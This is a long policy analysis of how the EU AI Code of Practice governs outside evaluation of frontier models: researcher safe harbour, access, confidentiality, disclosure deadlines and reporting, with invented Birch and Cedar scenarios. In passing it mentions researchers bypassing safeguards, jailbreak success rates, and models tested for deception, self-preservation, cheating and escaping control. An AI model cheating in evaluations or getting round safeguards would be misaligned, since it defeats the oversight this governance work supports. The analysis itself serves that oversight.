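Suppose a university lecturer is admitted as an outside researcher and receives Birch's helpful-only version. Testing only on routers in the university's laboratory, the lecturer finds that the model can break into a common type of office router, reports this through the provider's procedure and later publishes a paper. The provider can't sue the lecturer or close the lecturer's account over the testing or the paper. It can still criticise the paper publicly, because disagreement doesn't count as retaliation.

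An uninvited freelance researcher buys an ordinary Birch subscription, bypasses its safeguards in breach of the terms of service, and publishes the method after giving the provider due notice. The researcher has no financial tie to the provider and has met all five conditions.

The clause probably does not protect a researcher who tests a model without the provider's invitation. It covers "the independent external evaluators", which in context means those to whom the provider has given access. The researcher could argue that the definition of "independent external" does not require an invitation, and that protecting anyone who finds a systemic risk responsibly fits the Code's purpose. That argument is reasonable, but it is not a safe basis for testing a model. It is safer to apply for access first, or to check whether the provider's bug bounty or disclosure policy promises protection. Campaigners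 had asked for a safe harbour partly because of researchers in this position.

An evaluator with approved access sends Birch 1,000 prompts, 800 of which ask for help with hacking. An automatic filter detects the pattern and suspends the evaluator's account.

Anthropic's AI for Science programme, which gives scientists free credits, shows how easily this could happen. Participants are not exempt from Anthropic's usage policy, and the company takes action when an organisation's prompts reach a set rate of violations. That may be sensible for chemists, but a safety evaluator would quickly exceed almost any such threshold.

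The provider could argue that the suspension is not retaliation, because nobody decided to punish the evaluator. The evaluator could reply that the suspension was still a technical measure and a consequence of the testing. The provider's argument is probably stronger at first, but it weakens if the provider learns what happened and still leaves the account closed.

The evaluator's stronger argument is that closing the account breaks the provider's promise of adequate access, whatever anyone's motive. To prevent this, the provider can exempt evaluators' accounts from automatic suspension, name a staff contact, and agree to restore access within, say, two business days.

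### Who is bound, and who can enforce the promise

The promise binds only Signatories, so researchers testing a model from Meta, which had not signed by April 2026, can't rely on it. It doesn't bind public prosecutors, or a bank whose website an evaluator damages by mistake. It also doesn't bind a company that builds its own chatbot on a Signatory's model, so an evaluator who tests the chatbot needs that company's permission too.

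The Commission could treat retaliation as a sign that a provider's monitoring is inadequate. But breaking a commitment in the Code does not automatically infringe the Act, and a fine would not cover the evaluator's legal costs.

The AI Office may also not hear of a problem unless the evaluator complains. A Model Report must describe the access that outside evaluators received before release, but the Code doesn't require a similar description for researchers given access afterwards. Signatories must record the key decisions in their risk assessment, which should include how they chose researchers, and the AI Office can ask for those records.

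The Code gives evaluators no express right to sue. Some national courts might treat a public promise as binding, but relying on that would be risky. An evaluator should ask for the clause to be included in the access agreement, so that breaking it would also be a breach of contract.

That agreement needs careful reading because it may also contain terms that expose the evaluator to liability. Under OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research*, customers agree to hold the company harmless against third-party claims arising from use of the access in breach of its terms. If an evaluator signed something similar and a third party sued the provider over a test, the provider could seek to recover its costs from the evaluator and argue that enforcing a contract is not retaliation. The Code does not address such terms.

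### What companies had opened by late 2026

By late 2026, none of four large Signatories (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI) appeared to have published selection criteria under Measure 3.5 or to have opened a public programme offering all three kinds of access. Any of them may have given researchers access privately, but private access would not meet the commitment to publish criteria.

OpenAI's framework of May 2026 comes closest to covering such access. It states that the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", including independent third-party evaluators, but does not describe free access after release or a way to apply for it. xAI's framework of June 2026 lists user feedback, reporting channels and the monitoring of public forums among its possible methods after release, but not access for outside evaluators. The companies may have such arrangements without describing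 them publicly, because the Code allows Signatories to publish only a summary of their frameworks, while the AI Office receives the full version.

However, a summary could easily include the commitment. In METR's template for such frameworks, the fictional developer promises in one sentence to give evaluators the most capable versions of its model, with reasoning traces and minimal safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer.

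In 2025, before the Code, Google reported to the OECD that it might use additional external evaluators if it needed their expertise to judge how close a model was to a critical capability level. Measure 3.5 does not let a Signatory decide case by case whether outsiders would be useful.

The companies also run other programmes for outsiders, but these don't fully match the access the Code promises. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program* describes free API credits for research on AI safety and alignment, using the company's standard models. This is closest to the first kind of access, and a large enough grant might satisfy that part of the promise for some researchers. But Anthropic ruled out access to non-public or experimental models in a 2025 help page, citing the high volume of applications, which would exclude a helpful-only version. OpenAI has a similar programme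 of subsidised credits, aimed especially at early-stage researchers with little money. Neither programme is tied to particular systemic risks.

Bug bounties pay people for reporting faults. Anthropic runs several through the platform HackerOne, including one for weaknesses in the filters that block dangerous answers. Such a programme can reveal a way round a safeguard, but it does not show what the model could do without safeguards.

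Other programmes relax the safeguards for vetted customers. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives approved organisations more detailed answers on biology that could be used for good or harm, while still blocking help with weapons. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals apply to do work that its safeguards would otherwise restrict. Both serve people who want to use the model in their jobs. A researcher testing whether a model can help with biological weapons would need the answers that OpenAI's programme still blocks.

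The companies can evidently provide the access Measure 3.5 describes. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has given selected testers access before release to model versions without safeguards and to chains of thought. It could offer the same access through an API after release, with published criteria and an application form.

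## Protecting hazardous and confidential results while letting evaluators publish

Outside testing can expose sensitive information. Evaluators may learn how a provider built its model, which its competitors would like to know. The provider may see the evaluator's test questions and train the model to pass them. If a test shows that the model can help someone make a weapon, the transcript could also help anyone who reads it make one. The Code protects the provider's secrets and the evaluator's tests fairly well, but it is much less precise about dangerous findings.

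### Keeping the provider's secrets

Evaluators usually promise to protect commercially confidential information by signing a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), and the Code leaves its terms to the evaluator and the provider. Charnock and colleagues recommend safeguards such as rules of engagement that define what the evaluators may try, access limited to the information each person's role requires, and a reading room on the provider's premises for the most sensitive documents.

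Appendix 4.4 of the Code requires background checks for employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, "read or write access" to unreleased parameters or to the systems that control access to them. An evaluator who only sends prompts through an API can't read or change the parameters, so this rule should not apply to them. It could apply to an evaluator who records activations from inside the provider's computing cluster. Once the provider publishes the parameters, the checks no longer serve their purpose and the commitment no longer applies.

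The Code does not define what a background check covers or how long it may take, so a provider could use a slow or intrusive one to keep out a critic. The parties can avoid this by setting the scope and a deadline in the contract. The Code also lets a Signatory replace a listed security measure with another that achieves the same objective, so a provider could accept checks that the evaluator has already carried out on its own staff.

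METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) shows the internal precautions a careful evaluator can take. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers testing that model can generate or see its outputs. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations. The policy also warns against less obvious leaks, such as a model's name in a calendar entry on a meeting-room display. Even a truthful "we don't have access to that model" can reveal information, because a later refusal to answer would suggest that METR does have access.

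METR's policy is that staff should base comments about AI companies on public information and avoid sweeping remarks, such as that no company is close to a certain ability. As a result, the people who know most about unreleased models are less free than others to discuss them in public.

### Keeping the tests from the provider

An evaluator might send a model 500 dangerous requests, each worded to get round its refusals, and find that 150 succeed. If the provider logs the requests and trains the model to refuse those 150, the success rate on a repeat of the test could fall from 30 per cent to zero. With 500 newly written requests it might still be 28 per cent, because the model has learned to refuse the original requests but is hardly any safer.

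The Code has different rules against this before and after release.

| | Before release (Appendix 3.5) | After release (Measure 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Storing and analysing the tests | Only with the evaluator's express permission | Allowed, but only to assess and mitigate systemic risk from the model |
| Training the model on them | Not mentioned, but the provider would first need permission to store them | Only with the evaluator's express permission |

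The Code's rule for released models forbids Signatories to train "their models" on a researcher's prompts, but the Code's glossary uses "model" only for general-purpose models with systemic risk, so the rule does not cover a small, separate filter. A provider may analyse the prompts to reduce risk, and could do so by training such a filter to block them. Blocking a dangerous prompt is useful, but the researcher can then no longer use that prompt to measure how well the safeguards work in general.

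Evaluators can protect their benchmarks by withholding some of the questions. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry, recommends never publishing a benchmark in full. Developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so ISED expects withholding to work only if evaluators hold back a large proportion of the questions. The same reasoning applies to questions that a provider may have logged.

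Before release, the ban on storing tests can conflict with security. A provider that lends out a helpful-only version has good reason to watch for theft or misuse, and it needs records to investigate them. The more natural reading of Appendix 3.5 is that storing the tests without permission in itself "undermine[s] the integrity" of the evaluation, though a provider might argue that a security log does not. The evaluator can solve the problem by permitting a limited log. For example, the provider could record the time and number of requests but keep their content encrypted, and open it only if both sides agree that there are signs of misuse.

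The evaluator may have to release some material for the Model Report, which must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The contract should specify who picks the samples and whether they go through the provider.

An evaluator hired by the provider cannot easily check that the provider isn't keeping records. The European Commission is in a stronger position when it tests a model itself, because *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it require the provider to disable logging.

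### What the public can safely learn

ISED recommends transparency by default, with exceptions for test sets, datasets containing dangerous information, and methods for defeating safeguards. It distinguishes three audiences. Developers may need full details to fix a fault, trusted bodies such as governments can receive sensitive material under controls, and the public should get enough to understand the result without being able to misuse it. If an evaluator can't publish the questions in a biology test, it can still explain how it wrote and validated them, and perhaps give harmless synthetic examples.

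The argument for withholding findings is strongest for methods. Once a working way to extract weapons advice is published, anyone can copy it within minutes, it may work on other companies' models, and nobody can withdraw it. Publishing it to embarrass one provider could endanger people who never used that provider's model.

A provider has commercial reasons to keep failures quiet, and it can present these as safety reasons. If bad results are withheld more often than good ones, the published results are misleading even if each report is accurate. Suppose ten companies agree to outside tests, three get bad results, and two of those three withdraw before publication. The public sees one bad result in eight, or 12.5 per cent, although the true share was 30 per cent.

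In its pilot assessment of internal models in early 2026, METR let any participating company leave silently before approving non-public information for the report. The four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether any others started and left. Participants could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR flagged this only where it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies affected which redactions it contested. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about these limits makes the report more credible, but the same limits would matter more with a less scrupulous evaluator.

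Evaluators can avoid much of the conflict by publishing their conclusions and withholding the methods behind them. The public needs to know that a model failed, how badly, and whether the provider has fixed it, but rarely needs the prompts. However, outsiders can't check a conclusion without the evidence, so a provider could dismiss it as exaggerated. Someone other than the provider therefore has to see the details, and in the EU the obvious candidate is the AI Office.

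### The 30-business-day rule

The disclosure procedure that researchers must follow under Measure 3.5 can't let the provider delay or block publication for more than 30 business days from the date the provider "is made aware of the findings", unless a longer period is "exceptionally necessary".

Thirty business days is six weeks if there are no public holidays. If a researcher reports a flaw on Monday 4 October 2027, the provider can delay publication until Monday 15 November. An unfinished repair alone does not extend this period. The rule limits only the provider, so a researcher who thinks a finding is too dangerous to publish then can wait longer or never publish the details.

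A provider might dispute the starting date by claiming that a short email did not make it aware of the findings, and that the period began only when it received enough detail to reproduce them. Researchers should send a dated report that is complete enough to act on and ask for written confirmation.

The exception for longer delays is the weakest part of the rule. The Code says a longer delay may be necessary if, for example, disclosure would "materially increase the systemic risk", but a provider could offer other reasons. The Code sets no maximum for the extension, so in principle it could last for years. It doesn't list hazardous findings, so a researcher can't know in advance whether a result will qualify. It also names no neutral person to settle a disagreement.

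In practice the provider will decide first whether results can be published. A researcher who disagrees can publish anyway, but risks losing protection against retaliation if a court later sides with the provider. Most researchers will probably wait. The AI Office could give its opinion if someone asked, but the Code neither requires it to answer nor makes its answer binding.

The words "exceptionally necessary" still limit a delay to the time the danger lasts and to the parts of the results that create it. If a researcher can remove the prompts and publish the conclusion safely, the provider has no good reason to suppress the conclusion. A disclosure procedure could make these limits explicit by capping each extension at, say, 20 business days, requiring written reasons for another, and naming an outside expert to decide disputes.

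### Before release, the contract decides

Measure 7.4 is the main provision on publication for evaluators engaged under Appendix 3.5, who do not benefit from the 30-day limit. It requires signatories to include any available reports from these evaluators in the Model Report, in a way that lets the evaluators "maintain control over the publication of their findings". Including a report does not mean that the provider endorses it, so the provider has less reason to demand changes.

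This control is weaker than it sounds, because the same sentence preserves existing confidentiality obligations. An evaluator who has signed an NDA requiring the provider's approval has given up much of the control. The word "available" also limits it, because if the contract provides only for a spoken briefing, there may be no report to include.

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it agreed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. Both sides informally understood that the review was about confidentiality, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR had published its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under the same kind of arrangement in November 2025.

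The redactions in these reviews can be modest. Sato, who worked on METR's evaluation of GPT-5, later listed what METR had removed: details of the checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. According to Sato, none of this affected the conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on that, but listing the redactions is much better than not disclosing them.

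Evaluators can negotiate better terms. METR did not let the four companies in its pilot approve the public report. The companies approved the disclosure of their own non-public information beforehand and received a courtesy draft a week before publication. A contract under Appendix 3.5 could similarly give the provider ten business days to mark trade secrets and factual errors, but not let it rewrite conclusions. It could also let the evaluator state where it removed material and whether that affects the result. The simplest addition would be the 30-day limit from Measure 3.5.

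### What reaches the AI Office

Under Measure 7.7, a Signatory may redact the Model Report it sends to the AI Office only if national security laws that apply to the Signatory require it. The exception could apply, for example, if an American company had tested a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons against classified material that US law forbids it to share. Commercial secrecy or a government's informal request for discretion would not be enough. Permitted redactions could remove the most alarming part of a report, and the Code does not expressly require the company to describe what is missing. Testing with unclassified substitutes, which the Code lists as an evaluation method, would avoid some of these gaps.

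Under Measure 7.3 of the Code, a provider can also arrange for evaluators to describe their access and resources directly to the AI Office, instead of describing these itself in the Model Report. The evaluators send this information at the same time as the report. An evaluator who had only three days to test can then say so without the provider editing the statement. The provider decides whether to use this option, which does not cover the evaluators' findings.

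The Code does not forbid evaluators from contacting the AI Office about a dangerous result, but a broadly written NDA might. The contract should therefore expressly allow evaluators to report to the AI Office confidentially. Whistleblower law is a poor substitute because it protects people who report breaches of the law, and a worrying test result before release may not be one. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs pointed to gaps in the existing protections and asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated whistleblower channel that would, among other things, clarify the position on disclosing trade secrets. The AI Office opened a reporting tool in November 2025.

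The EU AI Act's *Article 78* requires the Commission (including its AI Office), national authorities and anyone else "involved in the application" of the Act to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in their work. They must protect trade secrets and source code, investigations, and public and national security. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, must keep it secure, and must delete it when they no longer need it.

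Article 78 does not stop the AI Office from acting on a danger. It leaves authorities free to exchange information and issue warnings, and the Commission may share confidential material with regulators outside the EU under agreements that guarantee adequate secrecy. The article's protection of trade secrets also excludes the cases in Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive, which include revealing misconduct to protect the general public interest.

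It is unclear whether Article 78 binds an evaluator hired by the provider. Such an evaluator arguably helps to apply the Act, but Recital 167 presents confidentiality as a condition for cooperation between authorities, which suggests that lawmakers mainly had public bodies in mind. The European Commission's July 2026 regulation expressly requires experts appointed by the Commission to maintain confidentiality under Article 78. No equivalent provision covers a hired evaluator, so its duties will probably come mainly from its contract.

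Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies, because they can assert trade secrecy with little evidence while regulators face a strict necessity test for disclosure. The claim about regulators seems overstated, since "strictly necessary" in Article 78 limits what authorities may request, and the rules on disclosure are separate. The claim about companies is more convincing, because in practice an official who must decide quickly whether a paragraph contains a trade secret will often find it safer not to publish.

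### What reaches the public

The public sees much less than the AI Office. Under Measure 10.2, Signatories publish summaries of their Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They may remove anything that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. CSET (2025) criticises these limits for significantly reducing public scrutiny of providers' safety practices.

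Removals for security reasons deserve different treatment from removals for commercial sensitivity. A summary that explained how to defeat a filter would help attackers, so omitting that explanation benefits the public. Removing a commercially sensitive passage protects the company, but it might also hide evidence that a test was weak. The provider decides what to remove on both grounds, and the Code does not require it to mark its cuts.

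An outsider who has seen the full text can reduce this problem by telling readers whether the missing passages would change their conclusions. For example, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it received a version that included five passages redacted from the public one. The Code does not require such a review, but a provider that wants people to trust its summary could easily commission one.

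### An invented case: help with a biological weapon

Suppose a provider plans to release Cedar, a model that runs only on the provider's own servers. A specialist team tests it for CBRN risk under Appendix 3.5. Two testers find that Cedar gives serious help with a biological weapon, even with its safeguards switched on.

The testers stop that line of work, move the outputs to isolated storage and tell their supervisor. Nobody else on the team needs to see the text. The supervisor calls the provider's security contact the same day and sends the details through an encrypted channel. The provider may not have known about the result until then, because it can't store or analyse the tests without the evaluator's permission. The evaluator gives it permission for the relevant runs so its specialists can reproduce the result.

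The provider can't release Cedar until it has brought the risk down to an acceptable level. But the Code does not expressly require it to inform the AI Office at this stage. A dangerous answer in a laboratory has harmed nobody, so it is unlikely to count as a serious incident. The AI Office will normally learn of the finding from the Model Report, which is due by the time Cedar goes on the market. If the AI Office agrees that the provider is acting in good faith, the provider can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. If the provider abandons Cedar, no Model Report is due and the AI Office may never learn of the finding. That would be a loss, because other companies may be about to release models with the same ability.

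The news could arrive sooner if the finding suggests that the provider's existing model is also more dangerous than it was assessed to be. The provider must then update that model's report within a reasonable time.

The public learns what the contract and the provider's summary allow. A sensible report would state that an early version of Cedar failed a CBRN test and that the provider added safeguards. It would also describe how the final version performed, but omit the prompts, the answers and the technical subject.

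Now suppose that nobody finds the problem before release. An outside researcher with approved access under Measure 3.5 discovers it in February 2028. If everyone acts promptly, events might run like this:

| Date in 2028 | Event | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | The researcher reports the finding to the provider | The provider gets the full details, and the 30 business days begin |
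| 8 February | The researcher alerts the AI Office | The AI Office learns which model and type of risk are involved, but receives no dangerous text |
| 21 February | The provider adds a new safeguard | The researcher tests it and finds that it works |
| 6 March | The provider confirms its updated Model Report | The provider's management approves the new assessment |
| 13 March | Five business days have passed | The AI Office has the updated report by now |
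| 20 March | The 30 business days end | The researcher publishes the conclusion and the fact of the repair, without the method |

The Code does not require the researcher to send the alert on 8 February. But without it, the updated report may take weeks, and people could be misusing Cedar in the meantime. The AI Office could ask the provider questions or warn other authorities. In an urgent case, the Commission can order interim measures if the evidence, on its face, shows an infringement.

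If the safeguard fails, the provider has a strong argument for delaying publication beyond 20 March, because even a bare announcement that Cedar helps with biological weapons would direct attackers to it. But the provider should then also restrict or withdraw Cedar, because the Code allows it to keep a model on the market only if the risk is acceptable. A provider that keeps selling the model has to explain how the risk can be acceptable if the finding is too dangerous to publish.

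The argument for delay would be weaker if the researcher had found the problem only in the helpful-only version. Attackers can't normally use that version, so announcing what it can do helps them little if the public version's safeguards work.

The exception works worst for models that anyone can download. If the provider had published Cedar's parameters, it could not fix or recall the copies people had downloaded. Disclosure might therefore increase the risk as much in 2030 as in 2028, and the provider could use a literal reading of the exception to block publication the whole time. But hospitals, laboratories that sell genetic material, and governments could take precautions only if somebody told them about the danger. The researcher could warn them confidentially through the AI Office and publish a general statement later. The Code does not set out such a procedure, so the parties would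 have to agree on one when people already had copies of the dangerous model.

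## Checking that the external evaluation was done

People who have to judge a provider, such as officials, investors or business customers, will rarely see the tests. Most of the evidence is in the Model Report, which a Signatory normally has to send to the AI Office by the time it places the model on the market. The public gets at most a summary and whatever the provider and its evaluators choose to publish.

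### What the provider must report about outsiders

The chapter by Samwald and colleagues spreads these requirements over Measures 7.2 to 7.4.

| What the provider must tell the AI Office | Measure | What the public can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Whether and how outside evaluators' input informed the decision to go ahead | 7.2 | Perhaps a sentence in the provider's summary |
| What access and other resources the evaluators had | 7.3 | Only what the provider or evaluator chooses to disclose |
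| At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation | 7.3 | No promise of any samples |
| Any available reports by the evaluators | 7.4 | The report, if the evaluator publishes it |
| Why it chose these evaluators, judged by the qualification criteria | 7.4 | Often only a name |
| If it used no outside evaluator, why an exemption applied | 7.4 | No promise of an explanation |

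A provider can satisfy the first item by truthfully writing that it read the findings and changed nothing. A better answer connects a result to a decision. For example, Birch's provider might write that it added a filter and had the test repeated because the evaluator's score of 62 per cent exceeded the limit it had set. Measure 7.2 also requires a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, so the AI Office can check whether the provider calculated those margins using the evaluator's figure or only its own lower one.

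Five random samples will often include a common fault but will usually miss a rare one. If the command line crashed in 20 per cent of runs, five samples would include a crash about 67 per cent of the time. If the model cheated in 5 per cent of runs, they would include an example only 23 per cent of the time. The AI Office can ask for "a sufficiently large number" of further samples, and 100 would raise the chance of including an example of cheating to over 99 per cent. The provider must also include any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, so it must include a known case of cheating even if the random draw missed it.

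Measure 7.4 requires a justification "if no independent external evaluator was involved", but doesn't specify that this applies to each risk. Suppose Birch's provider hires outsiders for cyber offence but finds nobody for loss of control. Read literally, the measure doesn't require the provider to explain the missing evaluator, because outsiders were involved elsewhere. The duty to use outsiders applies to each risk, so the duty to explain their absence should too, and the AI Office would be justified in asking for an explanation. This gap matters less when a provider relies on the exemption for similarly safe or safer models, because Measure 7.3 separately requires the provider to justify using it.

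If a provider sends an interim report first, that report has to cover the decision to proceed, including how outsiders influenced it. It doesn't have to cover the access those outsiders had, their reports or why they were chosen. Until the full report arrives, up to three weeks later, the AI Office may know that an evaluation took place without being able to tell how good it was.

Small and medium-sized firms may give less detail where their size and capacity require it. All Signatories must keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after release and give it to the AI Office on request.

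If a provider publishes a summary of its Model Report under Measure 10.2, the summary can be accurate and still omit who tested the model. In practice, outsiders learn more from the evaluators' own reports and from system cards, which many companies publish when they release a model.

### A checklist for judging an evaluation

The table can be used with a full Model Report or with public documents, though public documents will leave several rows blank.

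| Question | Good evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Is every systemic risk covered? | An evaluator or a stated exemption for each risk | One evaluator cited for the whole model |
| Who did the testing? | Names, relevant experience, disclosed ties to the provider | "External experts" and no more |
| What did they test? | The release candidate and a helpful-only version | Only an early checkpoint, or only the public version |
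| How long did they have? | Dates, computing budget, and reasons if under 20 business days | A few days, or no dates |
| Whose tests were they? | The evaluator's own tasks, with records of individual runs | A review of the provider's paperwork |
| Did the tests work properly? | Refusals, crashes and cheating counted separately | A single score with no account of failed runs |
| Who wrote the conclusions? | A report by the evaluator that marks any redactions | Only the provider's summary |
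| Did the findings arrive in time? | A report dated before the decision to release | A report that arrived after the decision |

A warning sign is a reason to ask questions, not proof of a breach. The most serious signs are probably a risk that nobody covered and a report that came too late, because good work elsewhere can't make up for either.

Readers should not penalise a provider for disclosing more. A provider that publishes the dates and limits of its outside tests gives critics more to object to than one that mentions unnamed experts. A missing answer should count against a provider at least as much as an unimpressive one.

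### The record in November 2025

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies against the Code's rules on outside evaluation. Much of its information came from the companies' survey answers, which outsiders can't easily check.

| Company and model | Outside testers | Risks tested | Longest access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Misalignment, such as deception and self-preservation | Not stated | By evaluators, after company review |
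| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named groups, including METR, SecureBio and Apollo Research | Biological, chemical and cyber risks, autonomy, deception, weaknesses in safeguards | Two to three weeks | By evaluators, after company review; METR published its full report |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed civil society and commercial organisations | Autonomy, cyber, CBRN, societal risks | Three to five weeks | Google's own experts wrote internal reports |
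| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed | Not stated | More than five weeks | By evaluators, after company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state body | "General safety issues" | Not stated | By evaluators, without approval, after release |
| Meta, Llama 4; DeepSeek, R1; Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | None mentioned | – | – | – |

This is a baseline for company practice more than for compliance, because Llama 4, R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 all came out before the Act's duties began on 2 August 2025. Their providers have until August 2027 to comply for those models.

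OpenAI disclosed the most. The nine groups covered three of the Code's four specified risks reasonably well, and some had access to a helpful-only or base version of the model. But the external evaluators finished only after OpenAI had deployed the model widely inside the company, so staff were using it before the outside tests were complete. That doesn't conflict with the Code's rule on testing before release. OpenAI also had the final say over which excerpts from the evaluators' reports appeared in its system card. One of the nine groups was the red team of Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. Microsoft doesn't depend on OpenAI's money to survive, but it has an obvious interest in the result, so the Code's requirement of a suitable conflict-of-interest policy would matter.

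Anthropic's entry lists two external testers, both of whom examined misalignment, which is relevant to loss of control. It lists no external testers for CBRN, cyber offence or manipulation. Other outsiders may have tested for these risks, but a reader applying the checklist would have to ask. The British institute received its early snapshot on 22 September, about a week before release.

Google's external evaluators worked on more subjects and chose their own methods, but they gave their analyses and raw data to Google, whose experts rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports. The public therefore can't tell which conclusions are the evaluators' and which are Google's. The AI Office couldn't either if it received only Google's version.

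In its survey answer, xAI said its testers had more than five weeks and a model without the usual safeguards, which is better time and access than any other company reported. Two months later, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no company appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 business days. They relied on public information, so both accounts could be right. Without the evaluators' names or results, outsiders can't judge the work.

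None of the entries lists harmful manipulation as a subject of outside testing. Microsoft's team looked at "psychosocial harms" and Google's testers looked at societal risks, which may overlap with manipulation. Every Signatory has to assess manipulation, so it is the first risk to check for a missing external evaluator.

### What 2026 added

The evaluators' reports from 2026 add the most information about Anthropic and OpenAI. METR published observations on Claude Mythos 5, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, and an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's models had a published assessment from one more evaluator than in the baseline, though the testing time was still short.

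These reports mainly cover what a model can do without human help and whether it might escape control. They contain little about biological weapons or manipulation.

METR's study of internal models in February and March 2026 is useful evidence that Google and Meta gave outsiders access. Because it covered internal models, it doesn't show who tested the models that the two companies later put on the market. For xAI, the 2025 survey answer remains the most specific public account.

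An evaluator's report doesn't have to mention Appendix 3.5. METR has done similar work for American companies since before the Code existed, so a METR report doesn't by itself show that the provider used the evaluation to meet the commitment. The Model Report should show this, but normally only the AI Office can read it.

### Signatories and everyone else

Of the eight companies in the comparison, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had signed the Safety and Security chapter by April 2026, according to the European Commission's list. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had not, so the checklist can show whether their testing was weak but not whether they broke a commitment to follow the chapter.

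In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that providers outside the Code do a gap analysis comparing their own measures with the Code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. If Meta had no outside evaluator for cyber offence, for example, it would have to explain why its internal tests gave equally reliable evidence. It could also commission an outside test and send the results without signing the Code.

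The AI Office seems to expect outside testing from non-signatories too. In announcing the report on evaluators' qualifications, the European Commission called the involvement of external evaluators "a key element" of assessing systemic risks, "as set out in" Article 55(1)(b) and specified in the Code. That provision doesn't mention external evaluators, so the Commission's reading goes beyond the text. The announcement can't change the law, and a court might disagree with it. But a non-signatory that relied entirely on its own staff should expect to have to defend that choice.

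Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, similarly concludes from the AI Office's questions that the office expects providers to have signed the Code or complied with its three chapters "another way". Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU and saw the supervision first-hand, though it also sells compliance services.

### Powers, fines and staff

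Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm summary *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The 3 per cent limit is the higher one when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined €15 million, which is 30 per cent of its turnover.

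Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing to answer a request for information is punishable on its own. This penalty may matter more for outside evaluation than the main fine, because the Commission would only have to show that it properly asked who tested the model and got no answer. Punishing a provider for having no outside evaluator would require showing that the provider's testing as a whole fell short of Article 55.

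*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limitation period for fines, up to a total of ten years. If an infringement ended in September 2027 and the AI Office took such a step in September 2031, it would have until September 2036 to impose a fine. A provider would therefore be wise to keep its correspondence with evaluators even after the model is no longer new.

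The staff is small for this work. In the week before enforcement began, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people, while *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) described a new team of 38. The two counts may not cover the same people. Soder and Prović's 2025 estimate of the number of models above the Act's threshold implies roughly one official per model, or fewer if the number of models has grown since. With so little time, officials will depend heavily on evaluators' reports and will probably examine a few providers closely instead of checking every Model Report in detail.

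The AI Office can draw on some outside help. Its Lead Scientific Adviser is Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist whose work includes model testing and evaluation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

### Who can tell the AI Office that something is wrong

The AI Office has so few officials that it needs other people to report problems. It has three channels for this, and some suit outside evaluators better than others.

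| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General complaint tool | Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement | AI systems that the AI Office supervises | No |
| Channel for downstream providers | Companies that build an AI system on someone else's model | Infringements of Articles 53 to 55 | No |
| Whistleblower tool | People professionally connected to a provider | Suspected breaches of the Act | Yes |

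Complaints made through the general tool must concern an AI system under the AI Office's direct supervision, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. Those systems include products that a company builds on its own model, so a complaint about the company's chatbot would qualify. It is less clear whether a campaigner could use the tool to report a suspicion that nobody outside the company evaluated the underlying model.

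The channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) covers Article 55. A hospital software firm that builds on Birch could use it to report that the provider had skipped its evaluations. But the firm would have to identify itself, as PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes, and it may not want to accuse a supplier its product depends on.

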